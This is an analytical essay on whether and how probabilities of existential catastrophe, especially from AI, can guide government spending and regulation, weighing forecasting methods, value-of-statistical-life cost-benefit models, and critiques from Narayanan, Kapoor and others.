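The third axiom is especially hard to apply to extinction. Nobody can spend a prize after everyone has died, so the woman would rather stake it on almost anything else, however likely she considers extinction. The usual remedy is to describe outcomes so fully that circumstances no longer affect their value. But Savage's proof also requires, for every outcome, an act that produces it in all circumstances. Johanna Thoma's chapter *Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that makes a person very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. The woman would have to rank this impossible act against all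 the others. The future of humanity is also too complex to be what Savage called a "small world", a problem simple enough for a person to think through every relevant possibility beforehand, and he thought it ridiculous to apply his theory outside such problems.

Coherence is worth having, but it doesn't settle whose number the minister should use. Savage's axioms, like the Dutch book test, allow absurd beliefs, such as a prophet's 99 per cent credence that the world will end next Tuesday. This matters little in most science, because evidence eventually brings people's credences together. Beard and colleagues note that starting probabilities matter unusually much for existential risk because evidence is so sparse. Suppose two people start at one in a million and one in ten, and then get evidence that is ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. The first moves to about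 one in 100,000 and the second to 53 per cent under the standard rule for updating credences, and they would need far more evidence to agree.

### What a refusal implies

The minister can avoid stating a probability, but she cannot avoid deciding about the programme. Let *C* be its cost, *N* the number of people alive, *V* the most she would pay to save one life, and *d* the cut in the chance of extinction. If she goes by expected lives saved, the programme is worth funding when *dNV* is greater than *C*, which means when

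*d* > *C* / (*NV*)

With 8.2 billion people and a value of $1 million per life, the programme justifies its $10 billion cost if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least $10 billion / (8.2 billion × $1 million), or about 1 in 820,000. If she turns it down, she acts as if it would lower the risk by less than that. If she also believes that it would remove 1 per cent of the risk, she acts as if the chance of extinction this century is below 1 in 8,200. If she would reject the programme at $10 billion but fund it at $1 billion, she acts as if the reduction is between 1 in 8.2 million and 1 in 820,000.

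Her refusal doesn't prove that everybody assigns a probability to extinction, whether or not they admit it. She may put a lower value on a life, and at $10,000 per life the threshold rises to 1 in 8,200. She may have a better use for the money. If $10 billion worth of bednets would save 2.5 million people, the programme has to cut the risk by more than about 1 in 3,300 to save more lives, counting only people now alive. She may also dislike long odds, or she may never have thought about extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges that probabilities derived from choices need not be a person's actual beliefs, though it regards beliefs as often the best explanation of the choices.

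Some critics reject expected-utility calculations altogether. Vaden Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (2020) instead presents decision-making as proposing actions, criticising them, and choosing whichever best survives the criticism. This describes good deliberation quite well. But one obvious criticism of a programme to reduce existential risk is that it costs too much for such a small reduction, and a minister assessing that criticism has to decide how large a reduction would justify the cost.

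The threshold is more useful for framing her decision than for inferring what she believes. She only needs to judge whether the programme would cut the risk by more or less than 1 in 820,000. Two advisers who estimate the cut at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 disagree by a factor of 100, yet both should tell her to fund the programme if they accept her value per life. An adviser who thinks it could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million can't tell her whether to fund it, because that range extends to both sides of the threshold.

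### Finding disagreements and keeping score

Hickman imagines two people who put the existential risk from AI at one in a million and 10 per cent respectively. Both would worry more if a cyberattack enabled by AI shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance and, if it happened, would raise his estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The second gives it an 80 per cent chance and would move only to 10.2 per cent. They have found an event short of catastrophe that both consider relevant and whose likelihood they disagree about.

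The example also contains an error that nobody would notice if the risks were described only in words. A 1 per cent chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand risk, adds 1 in 100,000 to the first person's present risk, which is ten times the 1 in a million he started with. Hickman describes the change in this person's estimate as tenfold, and a tenfold rise, to 1 in 100,000 after an attack, would have been consistent.

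Real disagreements can be just as wide. In Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a group worried about AI put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while a sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Karger, an economist, compares such forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that forecasters have answered since the 1960s. He argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that complicated policy questions are harder to debate without a set of probabilities to refer to.

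Stating a probability also lets people score the forecast once the outcome is known. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus published a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Hickman reports that its users' combined forecast was 34 per cent on 15 December, 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens. Lower scores are better, and these forecasts score 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09, while always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The first two are worse than that, but one question shows very little, because events given a probability of 34 per cent should still happen about a third of the time.

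Forecasters' record on many questions can support the probability they give for a unique event. Alexander gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, putting the chance that Joe Biden will be impeached at 17 per cent. No data on past Biden impeachments support that number. But if about 17 per cent of the events to which the team assigns a 17 per cent chance happen, an oil trader will do better with its number than with a random one.

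This is Alexander's best argument, but it applies only indirectly to extinction, because nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of it. Hickman suggests putting less trust in people who are repeatedly wrong about the nearer future of AI. That seems sensible, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to find out how success at short-term forecasting relates to success at long-term forecasting.

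### Taking a risk apart

An event that has never happened may require several steps that are each better understood than the event itself. Its probability is then the probability of the first step, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use such steps, without numbers, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* After something goes wrong, the harm has to reach the real world, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it, become a catastrophe for civilisation, outlast attempts at recovery and end in a permanent loss. They insist that evidence for one step does not establish the rest, and decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

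The list is useful, but readers can't tell from it how worried to be. If each of the six steps has a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance that all six happen is about 1.6 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it is one in a million. Someone could call every step "possible but far from certain" in both cases. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) develop a related method in *Conditional Trees*, asking experts for linked forecasting questions that would be especially informative about AI risk.

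People can break a risk into the same parts and still disagree about its size. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### How accurate a number has to be

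Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses of a probability claim. Weighing the costs and benefits of a safeguard requires the most accuracy, because the probability enters the calculation directly. To rank risks, we may only need to know that one catastrophe is more probable than another. Coordinating different groups can require even less, perhaps just an upper limit that everyone accepts as a basis for further work.

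In their later chapter with Fox, they take the stricter view that setting priorities requires quantification. This view is more convincing for spending decisions. Even if the minister knows that a pandemic is more likely than an asteroid impact, she can't tell which programme to fund without also knowing what each programme would cost and how much it would reduce the risk.

Problems arise when someone uses a number for a purpose it wasn't made for, such as putting a figure meant to draw attention to a danger into a cost-benefit analysis. Rowe and Beard want authors to state what their estimates are for. They suggest using such numbers to distinguish risks that differ by a factor of ten or more, never as precise values, and they warn that an overconfident estimate can do more harm than no estimate.

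Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number, but people misread ranges too. Rowe and Beard cite a 90 per cent confidence interval of 0.001 to 7 per cent for the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If the annual probability stayed constant, the probability of such a war within a century would be 0.1 per cent at the lower end and more than 99.9 per cent at the upper. Officials may take the midpoint as a prediction, or decide that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard think the high upper end is a reason to give the risk more attention. That is reasonable for nuclear war because we can count weapons and study near misses. As a general rule, it would favour the dangers people understand least, because ignorance also produces a high upper end.

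## The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without counting future generations

Some people who want much more spent on preventing extinction think the lives of people now alive are reason enough. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. If they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He means 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of the world's 8.2 billion people is 8.2 million.

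Gowers compares nothing with money. Governments have to, and many of them already have a standard way of doing it.

### What a small cut in risk is worth

Economists estimate how much people value small reductions in their own risk of death from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs, or from what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It is the sum of many small payments for small reductions in risk, not an amount for which anyone has agreed to die.

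$14.2 million is the current value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. If a policy lowers each person's risk of death by *d* and protects *N* people, then

willingness to pay = *d* × *N* × VSL

Suppose the US government is considering a $10 billion programme that would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, and it counts only the benefit to 330 million Americans. At the official US value of $14.2 million per life, the reduction is worth 1/10,000 × 330 million × $14.2 million, or about $469 billion, which is 47 times the cost. Each American gets $1,420 worth of safety for about $30. The programme would break even if it lowered the risk by $10 billion / (330 million × $14.2 million), or about 1 in 470,000. If the government valued all 8.2 billion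 people's lives at the same rate, a reduction of 1 in 11.6 million would be enough, but the official figure reflects American incomes, and people in poorer countries could not pay nearly as much.

Agencies also discount benefits that arrive later. If the programme's whole benefit came 40 years from now, it would be worth $144 billion today at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and $31 billion at 7 per cent. The programme passes the cost-benefit test at either rate, but many of the people it would save then have not been born yet, so an analysis that counts only people alive today works better over a shorter period.

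### Ten years of American spending

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* estimates an American's risk of dying in a global catastrophe over the next decade. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade at a constant rate. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them. An American's chance of dying this way is therefore about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

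Their package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and assume it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points, which is five-ninths of 0.1.
2. Among 330 million people, this saves 181,500 expected lives.
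3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, these are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only they count. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

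On the cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the estimated 1.85 per cent. If the true risk were a tenth of that estimate, the package would have to remove about a third of the risk to break even. So the argument can hold despite large errors in Ord's numbers, which are one person's judgements, but it fails if they overstate the risk by too much.

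### Why they want governments to stop there

The astronomical waste argument would justify spending far more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does, and Shulman and Thornley think this makes it unsuitable for democratic governments. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. It might also raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the world. Most voters have only limited concern for future generations, so they would vote such a government out. Shulman and Thornley add that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

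They also think longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit, because many of the best ways to prevent extinction pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and later measures tend to achieve less once earlier ones have removed part of the danger. In their example, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only another 0.25. The example shows that returns can diminish, but it doesn't establish that they diminish fast enough to make policy with the limit almost as safe as policy without it.

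Refuges are an obvious exception because they would save few people now alive, though their occupants might rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay out of moral conviction. If each American paid $5 a year, refuges would receive $1.65 billion annually. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more.

### How much risk people would accept for faster growth

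With AI, a government may also have to decide whether to allow a technology that could make everyone rich or kill them. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction for every year of use. Society chooses how long to use it. Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk, and *v* the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. Using the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

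*v* < *g*/*δ*

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and takes yearly consumption to be about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. This is below the ratio *g*/*δ*, which is 10, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. Society should stop using the AI when *v* reaches 10.

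How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, *v* rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years, increasing their consumption 55-fold and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 per cent, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and people should never start using the AI.

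In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask a similar question about a single gamble in which an AI takes over the economy and either kills everyone at once or produces very fast growth. ("P(doom)" is a common name for someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster.) The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting if growth would be 30 per cent a year with the AI and 1.75 per cent without it, and future wellbeing is discounted at 3 per cent a year.

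| Coefficient of risk aversion | Jones, 1% yearly risk | Jones, 2% yearly risk | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0 | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4% | 0 | 0.001% |
| 3 | 2% | 0 | – |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk-aversion coefficient above 1, in line with most estimates of how individuals behave, and conclude that society should not build such an AI unless it is almost completely safe. Risk aversion clearly has a strong effect on the answer in both models, but it can't explain why the models' answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000 when the coefficient is 2.

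Much of that gap comes from differing estimates of the value of being alive. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that they set present consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. With a coefficient of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. Jones uses 6, based on official values. Using Jones's 6 in Growiec and Prettner's calculation, with nothing else changed, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. The 0.28 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how safe AI has to be.

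Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, even with a coefficient of 1, people would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to make the AI safe if it otherwise carried a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. At 30 per cent growth, the remaining eighth would match today's consumption within about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. Their calculation has no end date, so it includes future generations, but at a 3 per cent discount rate about 95 per cent of the value of a constant benefit falls within the first century.

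Growiec and Prettner warn that this is uncharted territory, because nobody knows whether attitudes to ordinary financial risk apply to extinction. Jones regards his results as neither predictions nor prescriptions, according to Stanford GSB Insights (2024).

### How much to spend on making AI safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and gives future generations no value. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. That is more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened.

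In his main case, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

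These percentages look much too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model appears to compare one year's cost with ten years' worth of safety. If we count the cost of all ten years, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

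The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on this part of the model. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 per person and would be worthwhile if it removed about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. We can't use economics to determine whether it could do that, because that is a question about AI safety research.

### Estimating the effect of a programme

Critics can fairly say that the size of the reduction in risk is as hard to estimate as the risk itself. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), praises the boldness of Jones's paper but finds it unclear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. During the pandemic, by contrast, people knew what was killing them and what they were giving up to prevent it.

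Shulman and Thornley reply by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This clarifies what a cut of 0.1 percentage points means, but adds no evidence that the package would achieve it. Their argument about pandemics is much better. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1 per cent, so the measures against them would have to remove a fifth of the risk. Those measures would cost less than $32 billion a year and account for most of the $400 billion package. A government could therefore fund most of the package without estimating the risk of extinction.

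AI has no comparable record. Shulman and Thornley budget at most $10 billion for work on AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, that spending passes a cost-benefit test if it lowers the risk of catastrophe over the decade by at least 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10 per cent per century is about 1 per cent per decade, so the work would have to remove about 1/700 of the risk. If the risk is a hundred times smaller, the work would have to remove about a seventh of it, which is a lot to expect.

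### Values that come from small risks

Economists measure what people pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000 a year. People might not pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times as large, because their money is limited. This is a problem for Jones's $100,000, which nobody on an average income could pay in a year, although he suggests spreading the cost over a decade or two. It is hardly a problem for Shulman and Thornley. Although the catastrophes would be enormous, their package lowers each American's risk by only about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is close to the risks economists measure.

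The official values might also be too low. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths, because a population can replace people who die separately but can't recover if everyone dies at once. Lashkari similarly asks whether extinction is the same as the death of every individual. This reason for raising the values seems to depend partly on caring about descendants, so anyone who counts only people now alive should be cautious about using it.

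### The cost of delay

Safety measures that slow AI down could lead to deaths as well as cost money. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. If AI would cure diseases, a delay means some people now alive will die before the cures arrive. In slides from July 2025, Jones reports that people with high risk aversion should accept at most a 2 per cent chance of extinction in return for faster growth alone, but about 25 per cent if AI would also halve death rates. The limit is higher in the second case because rich people gain little from more consumption but can gain a great deal from living longer.

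One reply is that most of Shulman and Thornley's package would cause no delay, because wastewater monitoring and arms control don't slow medical research. Another comes from Houlden's extension of Jones's growth model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, in which the economy can keep growing without advanced AI. This weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

Neither reply shows that a pause would be worthwhile. Suppose advanced AI would halve a death rate of 1 per cent a year. Each year of delay would then raise every person's chance of dying that year by half a percentage point. If we count all deaths equally and ignore everything else, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, and a ten-year pause only if it lowers it by more than about five.

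## The case that the estimates are too unreliable for public policy

All of these calculations need an estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, or of how much some measure would lower that chance. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has an estimate good enough for a government to act on, because the evidence about AI is too weak to justify any particular estimate to the people whose freedom a policy would limit. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to companies or academics forecasting extinction.

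### Past cases, theory and judgement

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past cases, to a theory, or to personal judgement. Car insurers use past cases, and their estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers they choose as a reference class, which is accurate enough for their business. Political events are harder to match with past cases, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro could have been compared with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main questions of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

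A good enough theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Real probabilities can rarely be worked out so exactly, but those of asteroid impacts come fairly close. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. They can also use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

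Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method much less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and the method doesn't address loss of control.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it, using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. No model can measure its own chance of being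 wrong, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who allow for this are always guessing to some extent. Forecasters of asteroid risk use the guess to correct a calculation, which forecasters of AI risk don't have.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" and note that they differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with outstanding records.

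### How many forecasts it takes to expose an exaggerator

People often trust forecasters who have good track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record is very weak evidence of how someone handles rare events. If someone who was excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few of us would believe it. Extinction is also too far off for researchers to wait and see whose forecasts were right, though they can instead reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers.

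In one thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so G reports a one-in-a-million chance as 1 per cent. F is the better forecaster, but we would need an enormous number of forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing F score better.

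The number depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving 1 per cent to something that then happens scores −4.6. Let *ε* be the lowest probability G gives.

1. F and G differ only on events whose true probability *p* is below *ε*. These are a fraction *ε* of all events.
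2. On such an event, G's expected Brier score is worse by (*ε* − *p*)². Averaged over all events, F's lead is *ε*³/3.
3. G's expected logarithmic score is worse by *p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *ε*)). Averaged over all events, F's lead is about *ε*²/4.
4. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1 under either rule. The average of *N* scores therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*).
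5. F's lead stands out only when it is larger than this, which requires *N* to be greater than about 0.1 divided by the square of the lead.

The required number of forecasts therefore grows as 1/*ε*⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score. When *ε* is 1 per cent, F's lead on the logarithmic score is only 0.000025, and detecting it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Detecting its lead on the Brier score takes about a trillion. If G never goes below 10 per cent, *ε* is ten times larger, and the required number falls by a factor of 10,000 for the logarithmic score and a million for the Brier score.

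These results depend heavily on F and G predicting different events, because one of them may get harder questions. If both answered the same questions, those on which they agreed would cancel out, and the number needed would grow only as 1/*ε*². About 100,000 shared questions would then be enough to show that G never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Only about 1,000 of those questions would concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent. G's probabilities would imply that ten of these events would happen, when only about five would.

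| G's lowest forecast | Different events, logarithmic score | Different events, Brier score | Same events, either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 1 trillion | 100,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |

Even 100,000 questions is far more than anyone answers, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a track record could not show whether someone's 1 per cent should be one in a million. But G's estimates are accurate above the 1 per cent minimum, so a habit of stopping there can't explain an estimate of 10 or 20 per cent. Someone who regularly gave tiny risks a probability of 10 per cent would be exposed after about a thousand questions shared with a better forecaster. A person might still be accurate about everything else and exaggerate only about AI. Their record would then miss the error mainly because AI is unlike the other subjects, rather than because rare events require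 so many questions to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect exaggerated estimates. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in parts of the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The survey is good evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger to sell their products, but it doesn't rule out bias from who chooses to become an AI researcher, because that applies to academics too.

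Another of their reasons is weaker. They think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of the plausible range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. But the forecaster's best choice is the average. Someone who considers 1 per cent and one in a million equally likely to be the true chance should report about 0.5 per cent. That is half the high figure and about 5,000 times the low one, but it is also the correct credence and the one to use in a cost-benefit analysis.

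### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download would place a real burden on the companies and their users, so it would owe them an explanation. A forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent would not be enough unless the forecaster could explain the number. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore the odds in a way they can't ignore a law.

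Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports on a New York City Council hearing in October 2026. Former AI insiders said humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was. Council members who wanted to restrict AI would have needed the witnesses' reasons much more than their odds.

This is a strong argument against policies based only on a probability estimate. It is less effective against restrictions whose supporters can explain how the harm would happen and what evidence they have. It also applies much less to spending. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish licences for developing AI models from funding for defences against AI risks, and direct the objection at the licences. Most of the measures in Shulman and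 Thornley's package, such as vaccines and wastewater monitoring, restrict hardly anyone.

They developed the point further in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on expected instead of demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They consider export controls on computer chips modest, but a power to approve every new AI model would be extreme. They note that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The case shows how harmful mistaken caution can be, although nobody thought encryption could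 cause human extinction.

### Who defines the risk

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) ask who chose what forecasters estimate. They argue that the study of existential risk is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which defines the risk as the loss of an enormous amount of future value. The approach draws its idea of value from utilitarianism, longtermism and transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to transform human nature). In the 2024 version, they say that most people do not share these values and that the approach suits the interests of elites who are adding to the danger.

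An estimate of existential risk can depend on how the term is defined. Suppose a forecaster sees a 2 per cent chance of extinction this century and an 8 per cent chance that humanity survives but never settles space or advances much further. Under Bostrom's definition, the existential risk is 10 per cent. Someone who would be content with a long, quiet future on Earth would put it at 2 per cent, even if they agreed with the forecast. A government that used the higher figure would be acting on a contested moral view as well as an uncertain forecast, which makes the problem of legitimacy worse. It could avoid relying on that view by considering only extinction, or only deaths among people now alive, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis does.

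Cremer and Kemp also worry about funders' influence. They calculate that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million in grants related to risks from AI and $55 million to set up the research centre that later published Lohn's paper on p(doom). In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer describes losing friends and collaborators in arguments that included whether funders would turn against them. This is one side's account of a fear, but a field with few funders has reason to check that critics can speak without losing their funding. It would be hard to tell from the estimates alone whether a funder had influenced which questions researchers ask. None of this shows that the estimates are wrong. Most public institutions give little attention to the far future, so one small field that gives it a great deal might be correcting an imbalance.

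### Futures that depend on new knowledge

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better evidence could one day make the estimates usable, but other critics think the obstacle is permanent. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge, because anyone who could would already have it. The physicist David Deutsch makes a related point, that people in 1900 had never thought of nuclear power, let alone judged it improbable.

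Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg apply this to existential risk. In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg argues that we can't know what problems the future will bring, because they will depend on undiscovered solutions to present problems. A thousand years ago, no one could have foreseen factory farming or climate change. If one person says that AI safety work would cut existential risk by 5 per cent and another says by 10⁻¹⁹ per cent, Chugg sees no way to decide between them. He would still work on nuclear war and pandemics, because those problems already exist.

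Popper's argument rules out describing a discovery before anyone makes it, but not estimating how likely people are to make one. A drug company can't say which of its new compounds will work, but it knows roughly how often clinical trials succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend forecasting when AI will reach particular milestones, which depend on research that nobody has done yet. These forecasts can be badly wrong. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in 2022 leading forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. The mistake supports Chugg's scepticism, but it also shows that forecasters can underestimate AI as well as overestimate it.

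Masrani also objects on mathematical grounds that the set of all possible futures is infinite and has no natural probabilities. But tomorrow could also go in infinitely many ways, and a bus company can still estimate how many passengers it will carry, because it needs a probability for each number of passengers rather than for every way the day could go.

In reply to a commenter, Chugg says that people who admit their ignorance will stop looking for the best decision and concentrate on finding and correcting mistakes. This is sensible advice for most problems, but nobody could correct extinction, so anyone who follows the advice has a reason to guard against extinction even without an estimate of its probability.

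### Which future the number describes

A commenter on the 2024 essay argued that it is unclear what a p(doom) assumes about safety effort, a problem that would remain even if forecasters had much better evidence. An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth if nobody interferes is well defined. With climate change, we can at least describe a future in which people make no special effort to cut emissions. But without human activity there would be no AI, and making AI do what its users want is part of making a product that sells, so "no safety effort" has no clear meaning.

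Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction if governments do nothing, and a 1 per cent chance if they intervene. Two forecasters who agree on both figures can still give estimates that differ by a factor of five. One gives the risk if governments do nothing, which is 10 per cent. The other thinks intervention is 90 per cent likely and gives an overall risk of 1.9 per cent. If a minister hears "1.9 per cent" and decides that she needn't intervene, the risk becomes 10 per cent.

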